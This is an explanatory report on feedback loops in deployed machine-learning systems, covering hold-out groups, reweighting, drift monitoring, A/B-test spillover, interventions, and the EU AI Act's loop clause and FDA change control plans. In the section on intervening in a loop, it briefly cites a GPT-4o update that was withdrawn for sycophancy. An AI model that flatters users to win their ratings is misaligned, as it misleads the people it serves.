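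The log can reduce these numbers. Suppose the model changes care for only one patient in five and lowers their risk of readmission from 10% to 8%, while everyone else's risk stays at 10%. The overall readmission rate falls only to 9.6%, and a comparison of all patients would need about 87,000 per group. But if the hospital also calculated scores for the hold-out patients and hid them from the doctors, it could compare only the patients whose care the model changed with those whose care it would have changed. That would take 3,200 such patients per group, so each group would need about 16,000 patients in total.

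Gower-Winter and Krempl propose running a test like this before deployment, by giving each case one of two predictions at random and comparing the outcomes. They tried it on records from a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, in the centre or on the right. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section, but so weakly that the test detected the effect in only 52% of samples of 100,000. They found no effect in the women's section.

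The test compares averages, so it can miss a prediction that helps some people and harms others. It also checks only whether predictions change outcomes, not whether the changed outcomes affect later predictions.

### Exploration and reweighting

To learn about applicants it would normally refuse, a bank has to approve some of them as a hold-out group. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment in Nigeria in which a digital lender approved 4% of new applicants regardless of their credit score, unless they triggered a fraud alert. The researchers wanted to measure how loans affected borrowers, but the same design would give a lender repayment records for applicants it normally refuses.

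To use such records, an analyst can apply the weighting method from the patrol example. Agarwal and colleagues write the estimated average result of a decision rule π as

(1/N) Σ 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} rₜ/pₜ,

where xₜ is the context, aₜ the action taken, rₜ the result and pₜ the probability of the action. The term 1{…} is 1 if the rule would have taken the same action and 0 otherwise. Suppose a bank's model predicts a 30% default rate for 5,000 applicants. The bank approves 2% of them at random, and 12 of these 100 people default. Each default counts 50 times, so the bank would expect 600 defaults, or 12%, if it approved all 5,000. The 95% margin of error runs from about 6% to 18%, which is wide but enough to show that the model is wrong.

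The same data can test untried rules, as long as every action those rules would take had some chance of occurring. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that exploration data could evaluate a billion rules with as much data as 21 ordinary A/B tests would need. But the weights become large when the probabilities are small, so a few unusual cases can dominate the estimate.

Exploration can lower a system's performance only slightly. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated benchmark for debt collection, randomising 8% of decisions lowered the system's expected score by about 0.5%, though that score does not include the full effect on the cash collected.

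In *PIE*, Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023) ran a field experiment on Facebook Watch to measure the effect of showing users exploratory videos separately from the effect of training on the resulting data. They divided users into four groups. Two groups saw exploratory videos, which made up about 6% of what the service showed them, and two didn't. Within each pair, one group's recommendations came from a model trained partly on data from exploratory videos, and the other's from a model trained without that data. Showing the videos without training on the data lowered engagement by 0.53%, and training on the data without showing the videos raised it by 0.28%. Doing both did not change engagement significantly, but the number of users' strong connections to particular creators rose by 3.5%.

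A bank could detect a harmful loop by training one model on all its records and another on an equal number of records from applicants approved at random, then assigning new applicants to one model or the other at random. The difference in results would show how much the bank's earlier decisions were affecting its current ones.

### Correcting for doctors' choices

Doctors usually decide for themselves how to act on a prediction, so the hospital can't calculate the probability of each treatment in advance. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares ways to monitor a readmission model in this situation. One of the measures is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who would be readmitted under a given treatment.

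Suppose flagged patients have a 40% risk of readmission without follow-up visits and 20% with them, and the hospital wants an alarm if the risk without visits drops below 35%. If 90% of flagged patients get visits, only 22% of all flagged patients are readmitted. A monitor that tracks this overall rate would raise an alarm even though the model has not become less accurate. Monitoring only the patients without visits works if doctors choose them at random, but not if doctors skip visits for the patients who seem healthiest.

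The hospital can instead estimate each patient's chance of getting a visit and reweight the records. As before, this assumes no unobserved confounding. It also requires every kind of patient to have some chance of each treatment, an assumption called positivity. Accurate models undermine positivity, because doctors who trust a model make few exceptions. If only 1% of flagged patients go without a visit, each of them has to represent 100 flagged patients. The hospital also needs time between launch and the start of monitoring to learn how doctors respond to the predictions.

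Feng and colleagues considered three criteria for an alarm:

- **The average.** The predictive values for all patients fall below a threshold. This is easy to interpret but can hide changes that cancel out. If the value rises from 50% to 60% in one group and falls from 30% to 20% in another of equal size, the average stays at 40%.
- **Named subgroups.** The predictive values fall below a threshold in any group on a list. The hospital has to choose the groups in advance and collect enough data on each.
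- **Overconfidence.** For any kind of patient, the predicted risk is more extreme than the actual risk by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of five points, a prediction of 80% for patients with an actual risk of 70% would break the rule.

The monitor keeps a running total, called a CUSUM, for each criterion. With a threshold of 35%, the total falls by 0.65 for each flagged patient who is readmitted and rises by 0.35 for each one who isn't. If the true readmission rate among flagged patients is 35%, the total doesn't change on average. If the rate drops to 25%, the total rises by an average of 0.1 per patient. The monitor checks the total from every possible starting date, so it can detect a recent decline even after a long run of good results.

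In simulations where the risk suddenly changed after 500 patients, the uncorrected monitor was the fastest in some settings and among the slowest in others. It was fast partly because follow-up visits had already pushed it towards an alarm. Among the corrected methods, checking for overconfidence consistently detected problems best. It doesn't need positivity or a preliminary period, but its alarms are harder to interpret because they can be set off by a small group of patients or by a model that was badly calibrated from the start.

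Randomising treatment sped up detection when the risk had changed for patients with follow-up visits, because it gave visits to more people. It slowed detection when the risk had changed for patients without visits.

### CheckerBoard drift detection

Gower-Winter and colleagues designed CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection specifically to separate model-induced shifts from outside ones. It works in three stages:

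1. The detector divides the range of one feature into bands of width f and gives neighbouring bands opposite predictions, whatever the right answer is. After τ cases, it swaps the predictions. For case number i with feature value x, the prediction is 1 if ⌊x/f⌋ and ⌊i/τ⌋ are both even or both odd, and 0 otherwise. The brackets mean rounding down.
2. For each period of τ cases, the detector compares a window of cases at the start with one at the end. It records how the share of correctly predicted cases changed and how the share of incorrectly predicted cases changed.
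3. A statistical test, the Mann–Whitney U test, checks whether the two sets of changes differ.

Suppose a lender switches every 1,000 applications between approving only applicants with incomes below $50,000 and approving only those with higher incomes. If approvals encourage similar people to apply, the share of low-income applicants will rise and fall in step with the switches, whereas changes caused by a recession would not.

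The detector worked well in simulations with strong loops and long periods between swaps, and it withstood most outside shifts. It can fail if a group of cases drifts from one band to another within a period, or if sudden outside shifts occur more often than the swaps. It raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment, although the significance threshold was 1%.

The researchers also added artificial loops to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect on the water quality and loan data, except when the loop was very weak. It failed completely on the credit card data, where only 0.172% of transactions belonged to the rarer class. No one has yet tested the method on a real loop.

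The detector gives deliberately wrong predictions, which is the main obstacle to using it. A team can limit these by sending only some cases to the detector and the rest to its ordinary model. When the ordinary model had no effect on the data, it could handle up to 75% of cases before detection dropped significantly. When the ordinary model drove the loop, detection already suffered at 25%, because the model soon brought the data to a stable state. The detector is therefore best suited to low-stakes decisions soon after launch, such as which video to show, and a hospital could not ethically use it to decide who gets treatment.

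### Spillover between groups

Comparing randomly assigned groups is misleading if one group's treatment affects the other. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies tests in which two recommenders learn from the same pool of data, so each benefits from the data the other collects.

Suppose a video service tests a new recommender that shows more unfamiliar videos. Before learning from user data, the new one gets 9 clicks per user, compared with 10 for the old one. But the data it produces are more informative, so either recommender gains 4 clicks per user if all the data come from the new one, and only 1 if they all come from the old one. The table applies Brennan and colleagues' model to this example.

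| Design | New recommender | Old recommender | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True result, if everyone used the same one | 13 | 11 | +2 |
| Split users, share data | 11.5 | 12.5 | −1 |
| Split users and data | 11 | 10.5 | +0.5 |
| Split by cluster, with 80% of learning inside clusters | 12.7 | 11.3 | +1.4 |

In an ordinary A/B test, the old recommender learns from the new one's exploration without having to explore itself, so the service would reject the new one even though it is better. Training each recommender only on its own users' data prevents this but halves the data each one has. Clustering assigns similar users to the same recommender. It works well if the recommenders learn little from other clusters' data, but it makes the estimated difference between them less precise.

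Another design splits the videos as well as the users, so that each group sees only its own share. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used it on a large short-video platform. In an ordinary test both groups share the same videos, so the test can't show which ones exploration has made popular. With exploration, 119% more videos received over 100 positive reactions within a week of leaving the exploration programme, and about 50% more passed much higher thresholds within three months. However, a smaller choice of videos can make recommendations worse, and may hurt one system more than the other.

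In Brennan and colleagues' simulations, all three alternatives reduced the bias. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overstated how often users took up recommendations by almost a factor of ten. They also examined a real test that promoted recent content in a quarter of the countries on a global platform. Recent content became more popular in the other countries too, especially those where users' tastes were similar to tastes in the treated countries. This is consistent with spillover through shared data, but the analysis compared countries before and during the test, so it can't rule out other explanations.

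A team can also correct for spillover during training. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes giving less weight to data that a system would probably not have collected itself. This requires estimating how likely each system was to make each recommendation, which can be difficult. Keeping each system's data completely separate would be cleaner, but *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that this is often infeasible.

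People can carry information between groups as well. Doctors who use a risk score every day may learn which patients it flags and start treating hold-out patients in the same way. The comparison would then understate the model's effect. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning each clinician to only one group. A hospital network could assign whole clinics, but patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes, so each patient adds less information. In the readmission example, 20 clinics per group with 160 patients each would be enough if all patients' outcomes were independent. With a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes at the same clinic, the network would need about 52 clinics per group.

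### Intervening in a loop

Kang and Meira-Góes recommend investigating an unexplained change and confirming that a feedback loop caused it before choosing an intervention. This is sensible for a lasting repair, but a team doesn't need to know the cause before stopping serious harm. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update without first establishing how much users' ratings had contributed.

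| Intervention | Link it cuts or weakens | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude or label affected records | Changed outcomes → next model | The remaining records are not typical |
| Retrain less often | New records → next model | The model becomes outdated |
| Spread decisions more widely | Predictions → concentrated action | The extra decisions cost too much |
| Human review | Prediction → decision | Reviewers defer to the model |
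| Rollback | Newest model → decisions | The environment has already changed |
| Shutdown | Every link through the model | The loop doesn't need the model |

Excluding affected records can remove the cases that matter. If a hospital drops every patient who received a follow-up visit, most of the remaining patients will be ones the model rated low-risk, so the next model will learn little about high-risk patients. Labelling each record with the treatment keeps these patients in the data, but it depends on the same assumption about confounding.

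Retraining less often slows a loop that runs through training data. If each round multiplies an error by 1.1, monthly retraining roughly triples it in a year, while annual retraining increases it by 10%. The error still grows, and feedback through the model's inputs continues. Regularising the model may stop the growth, but the model can then settle further from the best result.

Spreading decisions more widely, for example by sending some patrols outside the predicted hot spots, also produces data about neglected cases, but the department still has to reweight those data.

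Human review limits a feedback loop only to the extent that reviewers disagree with the model. If a loop has a gain of 1.1, reviewers would have to decide independently of the model in more than 9% of cases to bring the gain below 1. A team can't tell from a 98% approval rate alone whether reviewers agree with the model or simply defer to it. To find out, the team could ask them to judge a random sample of cases before they see the prediction. If they agree with the model in 80% of those cases but 98% of the time after seeing its answer, they are giving up nine out of ten disagreements. Sometimes they may be right to do so, but the review then does little to limit the loop.

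Rolling back to an earlier model doesn't undo the effects the newer one has already had. The applicant whose score fell from 598 to 583 will still have 583 when the bank brings back its previous version. To roll back, the bank needs saved copies of the old model, the code that prepares its inputs and its training data. If the situation isn't urgent, the bank could roll back in a random half of its branches and use the others as a comparison. Switching every branch back and forth between the two models would be less informative, because the effects of one period carry over into the next.

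Kang and Meira-Góes list a temporary return to manual decisions and a complete shutdown among the options. Either one stops software from assigning patrols, which breaks the loop between patrols and arrests unless commanders keep using the same records in the same way. Neither would necessarily stop the loop through businesses. A shutdown requires a workable alternative, so a hospital should check that its staff can still assess patients without the score.

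### Withholding a model to learn whether it helps

The main ethical objection to a hold-out group is that some people go without a useful model for the benefit of others. In the pre-eclampsia example, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimate the risk without a score at 2.2% in one calculation and 2.35% in another, compared with about 2.0% for women who get one. That implies roughly 15 to 30 extra cases over five years among the 10,271 women in the hold-out group.

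Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that it can be unethical not to have a hold-out group, because everyone then gets worse predictions. They prove that the total cost of inaccurate scores grows at least in proportion to the population if a hospital either never updates its model or retrains it on data the model has affected. With a hold-out group and frequent updates, the cost can grow as the two-thirds power of the population, so a population 1,000 times larger would raise it 100-fold instead of at least 1,000-fold. The proof assumes that the true risks keep changing and that the hospital can't work out the model's effect from its ordinary records.

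The objection is weak while nobody knows whether a model helps. In the radiotherapy example, the model's policy caused 20 extra deaths, so patients in a hold-out group would have been better off. A hospital in this position is running something close to a clinical trial, which it can stop once it is clear whether the model helps.

The objection is much stronger once a trial has shown that the model saves lives. Keeping a hold-out group for retraining would then mean knowingly denying some patients a proven benefit, and the gain to future patients doesn't automatically justify that. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that no hold-out group is possible where it would be unacceptable for even one person to go without a score. They consider the method easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, where usual care is often good enough.

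A lender that explores gives loans to some people it would otherwise refuse. Three months after applying, the Nigerian applicants whom the lender had approved despite low scores reported better well-being, by 0.28 standard deviations, and the researchers ruled out large short-term harm to income and spending. But the first loans were only about $3 to $35, and 23% of borrowers in the study defaulted at least once. Much larger loans could leave some applicants worse off than a refusal would, so a bank should keep exploratory loans small until it knows who can repay.

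## What law and official guidance require

One sentence in Article 15(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, will soon require some organisations to deal with feedback loops. The EU adopted the Act in 2024.

### The loop clause

The EU AI Act's clause on feedback loops applies only to high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, filter job applications or serve as medical devices. Developers must eliminate the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or reduce it "as far as possible", and take appropriate measures to mitigate any such loops.

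An earlier draft, which *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes, required only mitigation and described the problem more narrowly, as "outputs used as an input for future operations". Read literally, that would leave out the refused loan applicant, because the refusal never becomes an input to the bank's model. The final wording fits the case better, since the refusal influences the credit score that the model later receives.

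The phrase "as far as possible" has limits. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that developers must consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and may leave some acceptable risk. A bank probably wouldn't have to approve every applicant to find out who repays; approving a small random share might be enough.

It is less clear which outputs count as biased. Meding (2025) points out in *It's complicated* that the Act doesn't define bias. He borrows a definition from a 2021 Commission document, which describes bias as systematic errors that create unfair outcomes. A lending model that keeps overestimating one group's risk fits this definition. The retrained radiotherapy model from the medical examples might not, because it predicts survival correctly for both groups, even though the policy based on it leads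 to more deaths.

### Related duties in the Act

Most of the Act's duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own lending model is both provider and deployer.

Article 10, the closest provision to the loop clause, requires providers to examine training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people or lead to illegal discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must also take measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. This duty applies whether or not the system continues to learn. However, Meding notes that on a strict reading it covers only the datasets, so it could leave out a lower credit score that affects the next decision but never enters the training data.

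Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs throughout the system's life. Providers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank's causal loop diagram could be part of this work, and its list of assumptions could show which risks to track.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires record-keeping, and Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after release. *RAI Guidelines* (2023) quotes a draft of the monitoring duty that required providers to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance. Performance data alone can miss a feedback loop, so a bank using such a system would also need a log of its decisions and a comparison group to detect one.

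### Dates and standards

As of December 2026, the loop clause does not yet apply to any system. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The new dates are:

- December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring.
- August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

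The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. The amendment's explanation of this rule doesn't say whether retraining on new data counts as a change in design. If it doesn't, a bank that launches a lending model in November 2027 could retrain it for years without the clause ever applying.

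The amendment also makes it easier to analyse feedback loops when the analysis needs sensitive personal data, which EU law strictly protects. A bank, for example, needs data on ethnicity to check whether its refusals discourage applicants from one ethnic group. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk.

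Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The Act sets general goals, and standards are supposed to explain how to meet them. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the robustness requirements in Article 15 need this kind of detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

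The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards. By September 2026 they had published one on quality management, EN 18286, but the one on risk management was still a draft, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The standard that matters most for Article 15(4), prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness, and its comment period closed on January 6, 2026, according to ISS, Serbia's standards body. Portail Qualité also lists drafts on bias, datasets and logging, all of which could affect how providers handle feedback loops.

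To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft standard could skip the final vote if the consultation on it went well. They would then address comments only in the standard's next version, so a complaint that a draft handled feedback loops badly might not affect the first edition. Providers do not yet have a settled official method for complying with the loop clause. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a template that providers may choose to use.

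### Four systems under the clause

The table applies the wording to four systems. The three lending models are high-risk because they assess creditworthiness.

| System | Does Article 15(4) apply? | Other duties that may cover the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen lending model whose refusals lower applicants' credit scores | No, on the published readings | Consistent accuracy, risk management |
| A lending model that staff retrain once a year | Disputable | Examination of each new training set |
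| A lending model that updates itself after every repayment | Yes | All of the above |
| A general-purpose language model trained on web text that includes its own output | Not to the model itself | Separate rules for general-purpose models |

Meding agrees with Nolte and colleagues that the clause leaves out systems that stop learning at release. Nolte and colleagues add that a loop in a frozen system may still fall under Article 15(1), because the loop can make the model less accurate and the article requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. That argument fails when a loop makes a model look more accurate, as a self-fulfilling forecast does. The risk management requirement is a better basis for covering the frozen lending model, at least if repeated refusals fall mainly on a group that discrimination law protects. The provider would then have to consider the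 harm even if accuracy stayed the same.

The dispute over yearly retraining is about what "continue to learn" means. Nolte and colleagues take it to mean online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as new data arrive. A model that staff refit once a year on a fixed dataset would then fall outside the clause. But the text contains nothing about how often a system learns or who starts the update, and yearly retraining can carry the effects of biased decisions into the next model just as online learning does. The problem with a broad reading is that almost any product that gets new versions could count as continuing to learn.

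Even under the narrow reading, Article 10 requires the bank to examine the new training data for the same kind of influence. But Article 10 calls for appropriate measures against bias, while Article 15(4) requires the bank to reduce the risk as far as possible.

The self-updating lending model is the clearest case of a system the clause covers. The clause applies only to high-risk uses, so a service that recommends cooking videos is outside it even if it learns from every click.

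Article 15 does not apply directly to general-purpose models, which have their own chapter of the Act, but it does apply when someone builds such a model into a high-risk system. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on a hypothetical recruitment tool that uses another company's language model. The tool's provider must meet the high-risk requirements but depends on the model's developer for technical information.

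That dependence makes feedback loops hard to find. Suppose applicants use a language model to write their CVs, some of the CVs end up online, and a later version of the model learns to prefer their style. The recruitment company might notice that its tool ranks such CVs highly, but it couldn't trace the cause without knowing what the model was trained on. It is also unclear whether a tool "continues to learn" if its provider regularly switches to the newest version of the model.

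### Change control plans for medical devices

A manufacturer of a medical AI device normally needs new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in 2022, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

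The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely impact. The 2024 version gives the details. The manufacturer should list a limited number of specific changes, how often it expects to make them, and whether software or people will carry them out. It should also explain how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and what performance the new model has to reach. The manufacturer must not release an update that fails its tests unless it can resolve the failure. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.

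The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates, so it avoids the Act's uncertainty about yearly retraining. But its questions for manufacturers don't include whether the device's earlier outputs altered the new data. In related questions, the FDA asks how the data will stay relevant as clinical practice changes and whether retraining could introduce bias. It also asks whether errors in the reference standard, which is the best available judgement of each patient's true condition, tend to coincide with the device's own errors. They could easily coincide if the doctors who set the standard had seen the device's output.

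One of the FDA's hypothetical devices shows how a feedback loop could get past such a plan. An intensive care monitor raises an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity, the share of unstable patients it detects, close to the original level.

In an invented example, 100 patients will have a crisis unless staff step in. The monitor raises an alarm for 80 of them and for 120 stable patients, and staff prevent 40 of the 80 crises. If the records count only the crises that happened, they show 60 crises, 40 of which set off an alarm, and 160 false alarms. A retrained model that ignores patients like the 40 whom staff saved would have the same recorded sensitivity, 67%, and a quarter fewer recorded false alarms. It would meet both targets, but its true sensitivity would be 40%, down from 80%.

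The FDA recommends keeping test data separate from the data used to develop the model. Separate test data wouldn't reveal this problem, because staff would also have acted on alarms for patients in the test data. The manufacturer could test the update on patients the device had not monitored, or ask experts to judge each patient's condition at the time of the alarm. It could write either method into its plan.

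### Whether to require loop analysis before deployment

One argument for requiring companies by law to look for feedback loops is that they have too little reason to do so otherwise. According to the Commission's impact assessment for the Act, quoted by Nolte and colleagues, businesses have to make sure their products work anyway, but rules are needed to make "substandard operators" improve. The case is stronger for feedback loops than for ordinary defects, because a house-price model can score better on its own tests when buyers copy its estimates, and much of the harm from a bank's refusals falls on applicants rather than the bank. A company that waits for signs of trouble before looking may also have no comparison group and no record of conditions before launch.

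The first argument against a requirement is that developers often can't measure a loop's strength before deployment, and a simulation can only cover responses that its designers thought of. A company could therefore write a long document that does little to predict what will happen. Meding observes that many of the Act's rules rely on internal compliance and checklists, and warns that standards for fairness can create a false sense of safety. He also notes that providers may not know how their customers will use a system. For example, a company that sells the same credit model to 20 banks can't tell from its own tests how each bank will respond to the scores.

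Cost is another objection. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that late standards made compliance with the Act more burdensome than expected. An analysis with no agreed method would add to that burden, most of all for small companies. Delay would also deprive people of any help the system would have given them.

These objections are convincing against a rule that requires developers to predict how strong a loop will be, but much weaker against one that requires them to trace how outputs could return as inputs or training data, state which links they are unsure of, and arrange to measure those links after launch. For the bank's lending model, this might take a few workshops, a better log and a small group of randomly approved applicants. The provider could trace the links inside the software, and each deployer could describe what its staff do with the predictions. Such a rule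 should also cover frozen models when their decisions can seriously harm people, because a refused applicant's score falls whether or not the bank retrains the model.

Nobody yet knows whether this kind of legal duty reduces harm. Europe's clause on feedback loops will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the systems it covers will then need time to learn from their own effects.
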